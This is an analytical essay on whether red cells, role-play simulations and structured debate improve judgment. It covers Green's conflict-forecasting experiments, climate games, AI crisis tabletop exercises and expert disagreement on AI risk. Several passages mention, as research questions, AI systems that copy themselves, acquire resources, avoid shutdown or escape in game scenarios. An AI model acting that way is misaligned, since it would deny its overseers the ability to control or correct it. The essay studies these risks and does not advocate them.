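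Officials who ignore a red cell are not always careless, because even a good unit's warnings can be mostly false. Suppose a surprise attack comes in one month out of a hundred, and a good unit gives a warning in 80% of the months before an attack and in 10% of all other months. Over 10,000 months, it would warn correctly 80 times and falsely 990 times. A warning would then raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 7.5%. More than nine in ten warnings would be false, but officials would still be wrong to ignore them. A 7.5% risk is too small to justify calling up the reserves, but easily large enough to justify sending extra soldiers to the border for a few weeks. If the unit has to object every month, officials should judge its warnings only by the evidence in them, as they would an assigned advocate's objections.

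The unit's success in 2023 is therefore hard to weigh without knowing how often it had warned of attacks that never came. The episode is better evidence about how Israeli leaders treated the unit's warnings. Creating a unit to question assumptions did not make anyone responsible for answering it, and leaders could leave its papers unread without having to defend their own assessment.

Red cells can also lose their independence, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. They depend on the agency they criticise for staff, promotions and access to secrets, and a director can withhold all three without closing the unit, or give it work that serves existing policy. The second Red Cell memo that WikiLeaks published, from March 2010, warned that European voters might turn against the war in Afghanistan and suggested ways to keep their support, such as having Afghan women speak about the war. The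 memo challenged a complacent view of European public opinion but assumed that the war should continue. One memo cannot show that the unit had lost its independence, since its other papers may have been more critical.

The Cipher Brief argues that agencies should train all analysts in structured techniques instead of relying on lone contrarians. Training everyone would avoid depending on a small unit that officials can ignore, but the British experiment suggests that a short course in Heuer's technique would not make analysts more accurate. A red cell could instead attach probabilities to its warnings and have an outsider score them over several years. Officials would then know whether the unit's warnings usually mean a 7% risk or a 70% one, and they could no longer dismiss them merely because the unit's job is to disagree.

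## Does playing another actor in a simulation improve judgment?

Red cell staff can write down what an enemy might do, but nobody plays the enemy and responds to them. In a simulation, other people play the other actors and respond to every move, so the players may reach an outcome none of them expected. If the real actors later face the same choice, anyone can compare the simulated outcome with the real one.

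The New Zealand electricity company Contact Energy ran a simulation around 1999, when the government split the rest of its own generating business into three competitors. Contact's executives played the managers of the generating companies in mock trading sessions. The players' behaviour conflicted so much with the executives' own beliefs about the market that the company ignored the result. Green (2002) reports in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* that a Contact manager later said the role-play had "already foretold the future", and that ignoring it had cost the company. This story is weak evidence by itself, because a company misled by a simulation would be less likely to talk about it.

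### Eight conflicts with known endings

Kesten Green and the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong tested simulations on real conflicts that had already ended. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combines the results for eight of them. Participants received a description of a conflict, usually with the names disguised, and a list of three to six decisions the parties might have made, including the one they did make.

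Some students read the description of the conflict and picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. Other students acted the conflict out, which Green calls simulated interaction. Each read about a single role before learning about the conflict, then met the players of the other roles and negotiated until the group reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. The group's decision counted as its forecast, so the players did not have to predict anything.

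| Conflict | Guessing | Students who judged | Game theorists | Students who acted it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand money from the government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players and team owners argue over revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
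| Steel company managers argue over buying new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria come close to war over river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses and their managers dispute pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average share of correct forecasts | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Students who judged the conflicts without role-playing did little better than guessing on average, and much worse in three of them. For example, only one in twenty expected the Dutch government to give in to the artists. The game theorists did no better overall. Those with more than five years' experience were right slightly less often than newer ones, and spending longer on the task did not help.

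The groups that acted out the conflict were more accurate than both of the others in all eight cases. If they and the game theorists had been equally good, the groups would have had a 1 in 256 chance of doing better in all eight. The groups' most common decision matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts. The game theorists' most common answer was right in three, so pooling more opinions does not produce the same gain.

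The groups did worst on the artists' protest, where only 4 of 14 matched the real decision by having the government give in completely. In the earlier paper, Green counts another nine groups whose decision was similar to the real one. Because a forecast can be useful without being exact, five people rated how useful each possible decision would have been, from 0 to 10. The groups' decisions averaged 6.6, the game theorists' choices 4.3 and random guesses 4.1.

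People who know about conflicts did not expect these results. Before Green and Armstrong gave talks on the subject, they asked 77 listeners, including academics, students, police educators and mediators, how accurate each method would be. The typical listener expected game theorists to be right 50% of the time, acting out the conflict 40% and unaided students 30%.

### Thinking about a role and acting it out

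Thinking through how each party sees a conflict is common advice, and a manager can follow it without gathering a cast of players. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this advice on nine conflicts. The 103 second-year university students who thought about the roles were right in 33% of their forecasts, and the 27 naval postgraduates, whom the researchers treated as experts, were right in 31%. Guessing would have produced 28%, and with the students' 107 forecasts, it would often produce a figure as high as 33%. When groups acted out the same nine conflicts, they were right 60% of the time.

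These results agree with the experiments in which imagining another person's view did not help people read that person's mind. They also show that a lack of facts is not the only difficulty, since the people who acted out a conflict had the same description of it as the people who thought about it.

One likely reason is that the parties respond to each other. If a negotiation takes five exchanges and a careful observer has an 80% chance of predicting each response correctly, the observer will get the whole sequence right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Players do not have to predict the responses, because another person makes them. But players can still respond differently from the real parties, which is presumably why groups were wrong in nearly four forecasts out of ten.

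Another reason may be that players develop the same biases as the real parties. Babcock and colleagues found a self-serving bias in disputants. This bias makes people worse judges of a case, but in a simulation it may improve predictions, because the real nurses and managers also read the facts in their own favour, and a fair-minded observer might expect them to settle sooner than they do.

Discussion alone does not seem to explain the difference. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, a thesis at Victoria University of Wellington, found that neither expertise nor collaboration between forecasters appeared to affect accuracy. Forecasters who used structured analogies, comparing the conflict with similar past ones, were right 45% of the time, which is better than unaided judgment but worse than acting out the conflict.

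Playing a part can also show how people behave once they have a job to protect. Green's first paper included a ninth case, in which the drug company Upjohn was in conflict with consumers over a product called Panalba. Green says the real board acted in its own interest. Only 34% of people who judged the case from outside picked the board's actual decision, but 76% of the 83 groups who played the board made that decision. Game theorists, who often assume self-interest, did even better, at 84%. Green later excluded the case because nobody played the consumers.

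The AI company's safety team may sincerely believe that it would stop the March release if a test went badly. If outsiders playing the company's managers keep releasing the model in that situation, the team has a reason to doubt its prediction. The exercise would show that people in that position tend to choose release, but not whether release is the right choice.

### How far to trust the forecasting results

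Critics of the first paper suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green therefore added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had themselves tried to forecast, such as fights over shared resources and responses to a new competitor. Game theorists scored 26% on the earlier conflicts and 39% on the new ones, while groups who acted the conflicts out scored 61% and 63% respectively. Acting out the conflicts also reduced errors by about as much on those that game theorists found easy as on those they found hard.

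The game theorists' forecasts may still not reflect what game theory can do. Green first contacted 558 people, and 21 sent forecasts. They were unpaid, and there is no evidence that they built formal models. In *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a commentary on the first paper, Armstrong argued that the design had favoured the game theorists and that the true advantage of role-playing was probably larger. Armstrong was not an independent judge, because he collaborated with Green.

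Hindsight is a bigger concern for anyone who wants to use the method. The researchers wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended, so those lists always included the actual decision. A company forecasting a live dispute has to write its own list and may leave out what happens, as Israeli analysts left out a limited Egyptian attack in 1973. The lists for the football and nurses' disputes date from before the outcomes, and groups were right in 60% and 82% of those simulations, respectively, so hindsight in the lists cannot explain the whole effect.

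The largest gap is the lack of independent replication. Green wrote in 2005 that only Armstrong's and Green's research had compared these methods on real conflicts. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to critics, Green invited advocates of game theory to repeat the work. The sample of eight conflicts is also small, and Green could not show that it represents conflicts in general. The results are a good reason to try the method on decisions that matter, but a company should track how well it works.

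Simulations would not take much expert time. Green estimates that ten simulations of one conflict take the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time, 40 of which go into writing the description. Green also found little need to match players to their roles. In the steel case, groups did about as well with random casting as they did when the organiser gave the leading parts to students who saw themselves as natural leaders or good with numbers.

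The AI company could use such a simulation to predict how the regulator will respond to an offer, such as running the most important tests in February in return for keeping the March date. Students would play the company's managers and the regulator's staff, and the company could check the forecast within weeks. Such a simulation would not show whether the chance of a cyberattack is 2% or 20%, because players can reproduce people's decisions but not a model's ability to write working attack code.

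### Negotiating a climate treaty

Simulations can also teach. Climate policy is a useful comparison for AI risk because people argue about it, the worst harms lie in the future and countries need each other's cooperation. In the World Climate role-play, participants act as delegates to the United Nations climate talks. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries took part between August 2015 and May 2018.

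Six delegations, including the United States, China and India, first read a short memo on their country's goals. They decide when their emissions will stop growing, how fast they will then fall, what to do about forests, and how much to contribute to or request from a fund for poorer countries. After a round of bargaining, a facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model that projects warming by 2100. In the organisers' experience, the first pledges always fall short of the goal. Delegates ask why, hear an explanation of the climate system and negotiate again.

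*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% completed both surveys well enough to be included in the analysis. The table shows the share of people who answered each of two questions correctly, and scores on four scales from 0 to 1.

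| What the survey measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that people are causing climate change | 74% | 85% |
| Understands how carbon dioxide builds up | 33% | 50% |
| Knowledge of the effects of climate change | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Sense of urgency | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Hope | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Intention to act | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The second question is the best measure of accuracy in the study, because many educated people get it wrong. Steady emissions would keep raising the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, because people now emit about twice as much as land and oceans remove. Many people think the concentration would hold steady instead. After the session, half of the participants understood that it would keep rising, compared with a third before.

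The study doesn't show how much the role-play contributed, because it had no comparison group. Every session also included slides on climate science, and many included an explanation of the bathtub analogy. An hour's lesson with the same model and no roles might have taught as much. Rooney-Varga and colleagues cite research that lectures achieve little in this area, but they leave the direct comparison to future work. They did check whether the gains came mostly from people who had chosen to attend, and found similar gains among the 44% for whom the session was compulsory.

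Participants with low initial scores gained the most, while those with high initial scores stayed level or fell slightly. On intention to act, scores in the bottom third rose from 0.61 to 0.72, and those in the top third fell from 0.97 to 0.95. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, since people near the top of a scale have little room to rise. Part of the pattern may be chance, because people who score unusually low once tend to score closer to their normal level the next time, even without a simulation. Only a comparison group could separate this effect from learning.

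Participants whose politics might have put them off the simulation also learned from it. Among Americans who opposed government regulation of free markets, the share who knew that people cause climate change rose from 65% to 82%. Among those who favoured regulation, it rose from 86% to 91%. The study reports that the remaining nine-point gap was not statistically significant, but it used a very strict threshold because it ran 104 tests. The gap would have been significant at an ordinary threshold.

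Participants whose sense of urgency or hope grew also tended to report a stronger intention to act, but gains in knowledge were not linked to intention. As for actual behaviour, Climate Interactive's *New Study* reports that many of over 1,200 participants took real-world action that they attributed to the simulation. However, the organisation helped to develop World Climate, and people may be wrong about why they changed their habits.

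AI exercises can also frighten people without informing them. After a simulated cyberattack, a regulator might feel more alarmed and press harder for a delay, while the company's managers might feel more hopeful, though none of them would have new evidence about the model.

World Climate's survey also had no questions about the other delegations. A student from Massachusetts who plays an Indian delegate may come to understand India's reasons better or may just act out a stereotype, and the results don't show which.

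### Residents and officials in one room

Rumore, Schenk and Susskind (2016) looked for changes in how participants saw each other. *Role-play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement* describes two projects on adapting to rising seas and heavier storms, in which the players were people who would have to deal with these problems in real life.

In Rotterdam, Singapore and Boston, 76 planners, officials and others with an interest in transport argued in character over whether to change the plans for a new highway because of uncertain climate risks. In each of four coastal towns and cities in New England, between 110 and 170 people played a game about an invented town with problems like their own. Public officials and residents played together. All participants had a confidential description of their role and discussed the game afterwards. In New England, 510 people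 completed questionnaires before and after the game, and 140 of them gave interviews four to six weeks later.

The researchers reported that more than half of those interviewed showed greater empathy for other viewpoints. One participant recalled, "You had to sit down and say: maybe this guy has a point." Participants still remembered the exercise when they were interviewed weeks later, but the researchers did not test whether they could state an opponent's view in terms the opponent would accept. People who enjoyed an exercise may also tell its organisers that it broadened their minds even if it did not.

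On average, New England participants became more confident that their town could adapt. Those who started out very confident became slightly less so, saying they had not realised how hard adapting would be. If this drop is more than regression to the mean, it is what an overconfident group needs. Some players in the three large cities also lost confidence, citing specific problems such as inflexible rules and a lack of skilled staff.

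The players in the three cities changed their minds about where uncertainty comes from. One had thought uncertainty was a minor problem, but saw it grow after meeting people with other agendas and priorities. Many were surprised that the main obstacles were institutional rather than scientific. Role-play has an obvious advantage over a lecture for this kind of lesson because the players run into the obstacles themselves.

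Some of the other results are harder to interpret. After the New England games, 72% of participants supported a consensus-building approach to adaptation in their town, the approach the game used. They may have seen that it worked, or just got used to it. The towns later began to use the project's climate projections in their planning, but Rumore and colleagues credit the two-year project as a whole, which also included local research and public meetings.

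Like the World Climate study, these projects had no comparison group. Rumore and colleagues warn that the games simplify reality and are not meant to give participants the real-world answer. They recommend the games for starting a conversation, which the games seem to do well. One resident said that a meeting without the role-play would have produced a few ideas, while the role-play forced people to raise the subject.

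### Playing out an AI crisis

Organisers of AI exercises want to train people who may have to handle a crisis, and many also hope to learn what would happen in one. The best-documented series is Intelligence Rising, a strategy game whose designers include the researchers Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher. Teams play governments and leading AI companies over several simulated years, deciding what to research, what to regulate and whether to cooperate.

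In 2024 the designers published lessons from 43 games, based on the experience of their own facilitators. Races between developers made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Theft of AI technology mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators had watched many hours of play, but they had also helped run the games, and they were recalling patterns rather than scoring players' judgments against a correct answer.

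RAND's Day After AGI exercises are about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Participants play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that discusses security crises before the president decides. They have to agree on what to advise the president. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran its own crisis simulation in April 2025.

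The same month, a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems overtake people within a few years. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises while working on it and has since invited others to play. Players take roles such as the American president, the head of a leading AI company, the Chinese leadership and the AI systems themselves.

Like a premortem, these exercises can be useful even if the crisis they simulate is unlikely or their ending is wrong. Suppose the player who represents the Department of Homeland Security asks who may legally order a data centre to shut down, and nobody at the table knows. Someone can look up the answer the next day, and if no official has that power, the government learns this before a crisis in which it would need it.

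### When the rules decide the ending

An outcome that recurs in game after game can look like a finding about the world. An invented game shows why it may not be. Three AI companies race for five turns, and the rules give each company a 10% chance of a serious accident per turn. The chance that at least one accident happens is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ = 79%.

Over 43 games, the facilitators would see about 34 accidents and might conclude that races usually end badly. If the designers had written 2% instead of 10%, the chance of an accident in each game would be 26%, and the facilitators would see about 11. The real world is the same in both versions, and playing 400 games would only give a more precise estimate of the number the designers chose.

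Real games are less mechanical than this, and players can surprise their designers, but every game needs similar assumptions. Designers decide how fast AI improves, how easily a spy can steal it, and whether the other side can verify a treaty. In a game with AI systems as characters, someone also has to decide what those systems want, though nobody knows what future systems will want. A crisis exercise starts with a crisis, so players can't learn from it how often crises occur.

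Players bring assumptions too. People who volunteer for a game about AI catastrophe are probably more worried about it than most, and someone who thinks company bosses are reckless will play a reckless one. Players may also overestimate how selfish a rival is, as Epley and colleagues' negotiators did. If the players who represent China and America make this mistake about each other, they can start a race in the game that neither government would have chosen.

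World Climate has the same problem with its first round, which always falls short. The pledges often resemble those that countries made in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and lead to about 3.3 °C of warming by 2100. The game may capture how countries bargain, but the resemblance may also arise because memos tell each delegation its country's goals and players have heard about Paris. The climate model's designers did, however, check it against temperature and emissions records going back to 1850. No AI exercise has a comparable model, because nobody has a record of how advanced AI systems behave over decades.

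Green's simulations also depended on the description and the roles. But Green could check how much these distorted the results by comparing them with how each conflict actually ended. In the artists' protest, groups usually came close to the real outcome but still missed it. There is no such test yet for the lessons of the AI games.

Playing through a scenario may make it seem more likely, as explaining an invented event does. If the AI system always escapes in the scenario, the players' judgments would all shift in the same direction, so the shifts would not cancel out as they can between debaters on opposite sides.

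No published result from Intelligence Rising, RAND's exercises, the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation or the *AI 2027* games compares the judgment of players with that of similar non-players. Players' reports that they learned a lot cannot substitute for that comparison, because people can feel sure of what they have only imagined, as the couples studied by Eyal and colleagues did.

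Such a comparison would be easy to arrange at the next exercise. Organisers could randomly assign half the people who sign up to play, and give the other half the same briefing and the same number of hours to discuss it. Both halves would then forecast questions that will be settled within a few months, such as whether a government will demand a delay to a particular release or whether a company will publish its test results on time, and the organisers would score the forecasts with the Brier rule. They could also repeat Green's experiment with AI decisions, by running the game on ones that governments and companies have already made but the players don't know about, and counting how many groups reach the real outcome. If the game did no better than guessing on past decisions, it would be a poor guide to an unprecedented crisis.

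## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk had to state each other's case?

People who play a worried regulator in a crisis game may not be worried themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run two projects with people who really disagree about AI risk, recording their estimates before and after they argued with each other. In the second project, participants also had to summarise each other's views.

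### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in a particular danger, such as AI or nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants worked together and had incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially moved the other after four months of discussion.

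Readers offered several explanations for the continued disagreement. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they could not absorb them in a few months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant noticed nobody with much expertise in machine learning, and another thought the teams talked less as the tournament went on. Other readers suspected the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. All these explanations imply that better participants and longer, closer discussion would bring the two sides together.

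### Eight weeks of paired calls

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a second project that tested this in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version in December 2025.

The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

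Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people would be alive or the world economy would produce less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI systems take control but leave billions of people alive would not count.

Participants debated on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when an argument turned hostile. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger question. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls.

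The calls came close to following Rapoport's rule, since a caller could object to a poor summary on the spot, but nobody had to keep trying until the other person accepted the summary. The sceptics also spent more time on the project, a median of 80 hours against 31 for the concerned participants. The sceptics had a reading list on AI risk and three sessions with experts on the subject, while the concerned group had no equivalent programme on the sceptics' arguments.

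### How well each side knew the other's case

In a final survey, participants named each side's three best arguments. The researchers grouped the answers, which makes it possible to compare how each side described its own case with how its opponents described it.

| Argument | Named by its own side | Named by the other side |
|---|---|---|
| **For low risk** | | |
| Many things would all have to go wrong | Yes | Yes |
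| Killing everyone is hard | Yes | Yes |
| The case for danger is theoretical | Yes | Yes |
| People would probably bring dangerous AI under control | Yes | Yes |
| There is little evidence that AI would want to harm people | Yes | No |
| 2100 is too soon | Yes | No |
| **For high risk** | | |
| Many things would all have to go right for people to survive | Yes | No |
| Past rates are a poor guide to something unprecedented | Yes | Yes |
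| AI is improving fast | Yes | Yes |
| Almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals people intend | Yes | Yes |
| Competition makes developers careless | Yes | Yes |

Each side reproduced most of the other's case, and Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement. That is reasonable, but the evidence for understanding is weaker than in an ideological Turing test, because the researchers compared the lists themselves instead of having judges guess who had written each one. They also did not ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some volunteered that it had not.

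The gaps in the lists were few but important. The concerned group's answers had no heading for timing or for what an AI would want, although a few members mentioned delays in putting AI to use. The researchers identify these two subjects as the main sources of the long-term disagreement.

A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival depends on many things going right. A concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi had explained on the forum why this matters. Sceptics tend to list the steps that lead to extinction and multiply their probabilities, while worriers do the same with the steps that lead to survival.

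Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four steps and each has a 30% chance of going badly. If extinction requires all four to go badly, its probability is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If survival requires all four to go well, its probability is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of extinction. Two people could therefore agree on the odds of every step and still give probabilities of extinction almost a hundredfold apart. Someone who can repeat the other side's arguments about fast progress and careless companies, but doesn't know which of these two assumptions the other side makes, has missed the source of much of the difference.

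### What moved the estimates

| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the start, the medians differed 250-fold, the difference that Lohn later reanalysed. At the end they still differed about 170-fold.

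Even the fall in the group's median from 25% to 20% is weak evidence of persuasion. The median of an 11-person group is the sixth-highest estimate, and the participant who held it moved from 25% to 20% because people in positions of influence had started to take AI risk more seriously than expected. Had this participant not moved, the median would have stayed at 25%.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six pointed to how governments and the public reacted in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, which accounts for more than half of the fall in the group's average. A fourth participant had found evidence that early humans wiped out fewer of their relatives than the participant had thought, and a fifth gave no reason. Only the sixth, who went from 65% to 55%, credited the discussions, which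 had made a future with AI in control but people still alive seem more likely.

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Some of the increases came from the exchange. One sceptic raised their estimate after learning more about the risks that AI developers perceive, and another after coming to think that an AI might have no connection with people at all. A third first raised their estimate because of the arguments about AI seeking power, but ended lower than before because new regulation seemed likely to slow the technology down.

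### What a crux is worth

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four more careful questions, one with a 2070 horizon and three with a 2030 horizon. For each question, they estimated the chance of a yes and the chance of a catastrophe after a yes. Together with their current estimate of catastrophe, these determine the estimate after a no, because the estimates after a yes and a no, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the current one.

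Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk at 25% and has found a crux with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

One sceptic discovered this rule during a call. They saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards, so they realised that their current estimate must be too low and raised it tenfold.

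Since the average cannot change, the value of a crux lies in how far the two possible answers would spread the estimates. To measure it, the researchers use a logarithmic score. When an estimate moves from *p* to *q*, the gain is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

In the example the gain is 0.123 after a yes and 0.006 after a no, so the crux is worth 0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.006, or about 0.029. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562 to the same person, so the crux provides about 5% of that information. The concerned group's best personal cruxes typically provided about 5%, and the sceptics' about 10%.

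A very good crux would end the argument. Suppose the company and the regulator agree that the risk of a serious attack is 21% if hired testers can break into a copy of a hospital network with the model's help, and 1% if they can't. The company thinks the testers have a 5% chance of succeeding and the regulator thinks they have a 95% chance, which gives the 2% and 20% risk estimates they started with. Once the test is over, they will agree on the risk, whatever the result.

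### The best crux and one percentage point

The researchers found nothing similar for AI catastrophe. The crux that brought the most pairs closer was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

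For this crux, the researchers selected the middle-ranked of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, and gave the two people the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

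A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would bring them closer, but they would still differ by 19 points. With a compromise estimate of 22% for the chance of a yes, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the improvement is 5%.

Even that narrowing depends on using a compromise probability. If Yael is right that a yes has a 31.5% chance, the expected gap stays at 22.7 percentage points. If Blake is right, it shrinks to 20.9. So we should expect the crux to narrow the dispute only if the worried side has overestimated how soon these abilities will appear.

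Other questions showed whose judgment each side trusts. The table gives the median answers to four of them. The medians can come from different people, so they don't always average out as one person's answers would.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% | 25% | 23% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
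| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32% | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 17% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

Apart from the question about 2070, the most valuable crux for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the safety researchers would not change their estimates at all if those researchers became less worried. One explained that the safety researchers think so differently that their change of mind would not be a reason to follow. The study's researchers suggest that participants treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something important has happened. A group that distrusts the other's reasoning has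 no reason to treat the other's change of mind that way.

People may not be good at predicting their own changes of mind. Participants considered a scenario in which AI caused two disasters, the second much larger than the first. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. After an hour's thought on nearly the same question, the group's median answer was 17%, lower than its estimate without any disaster, perhaps because people expected the world to react. Concerned participants also said new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but three of them later lowered their estimates because of the political reaction.

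### Waiting for 2030

The question about METR can resolve yes at any time before its deadline of 31 December 2030, but it can resolve no only once the deadline passes. Only a no would bring Blake's and Yael's views closer, so the crux has had little chance so far to have the effect the researchers hoped for.

It may not do so in 2030 either, because the two sides could read the same result differently. A sceptic with the pseudonym James pointed out that models might have the three abilities "but only barely", and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants would be less worried after a yes, since it would mean evaluators had caught the danger in time. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was confused about what the wording required. The reader thought that one version of avoiding shutdown would take a team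 of engineers for a large model that needs specialised hardware, and would be much harder than the other abilities.

Other questions on the list would hardly narrow the gap, whatever the answer. One was whether, by 2030, an AI system would solve one of a set of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems. The sceptics thought this 20% likely and the concerned group 10%, but neither group expected it to matter much. If the answer were yes, the median estimate of the risk would be 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

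### Disagreeing about when

The most useful discovery came from a survey that one participant suggested. It covered a wider set of bad outcomes that AI could cause over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
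| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The groups almost agree about the danger over the whole period, but the concerned group expects it to come this century or hardly at all, while the sceptics spread the risk over the centuries. They also differ on when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, while three sceptics said never.

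Many sceptics considered themselves concerned about AI risk. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies. A minister who read only the headline figures might have concluded that the sceptics wanted nothing done.

The survey made the disagreement clearer without changing anyone's position. But participants didn't have to summarise anyone's views to fill it in, and the researchers could have sent it out in the first week. The discussion did help one participant see which question to ask.

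### Why so little movement?

One explanation is that stating an opponent's case does not persuade people, which would fit Caplan's boast that he could pass as a liberal without becoming one. But the students in Gamba and colleagues' experiment who had to argue for the opposite side as if they believed it did change their views. The forecasters only had to summarise the opposing view, and they knew the subject well enough to have their objections ready. Since summarising was only one of the project's many activities, we cannot tell what effect it had.

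Rosenberg and colleagues lean towards explaining the disagreement as a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, and they put more trust in arguments with many steps. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it would be more extraordinary for AI to kill everyone or for humanity to survive alongside something smarter.

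It is not clear how general this difference is. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments on all subjects or only on this one, which may mean it is making an exception for an idea it is attached to. Another commenter suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while someone who expects no break can point to the past. The project could not distinguish these possibilities because it covered only AI. Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast guests they studied disagreed mostly about cause and effect, which fits a dispute about how far to trust a chain of reasoning, but their study also covered only AI.

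The selection of participants probably explains more. The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly and left out those in the middle, who might have been easiest to persuade. They also wanted people who could defend their position, and such people have usually heard the objections. The researchers also named the two groups, which may have made it harder for participants to change sides. Extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle even without discussion, so the small convergence is even weaker evidence of persuasion.

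The project also had no comparison group, and public discussion of AI changed so much in those two months that anyone's estimate might have moved. The researchers could have asked another 22 people with similar views to make forecasts in April and at the end of May, without any calls. If the concerned members of that group had also gone from 25% to 20%, the calls would have had no effect on the concerned participants' estimates. If their estimates had fallen to 15% because of the political news, the calls might even have kept the participants' estimates up.

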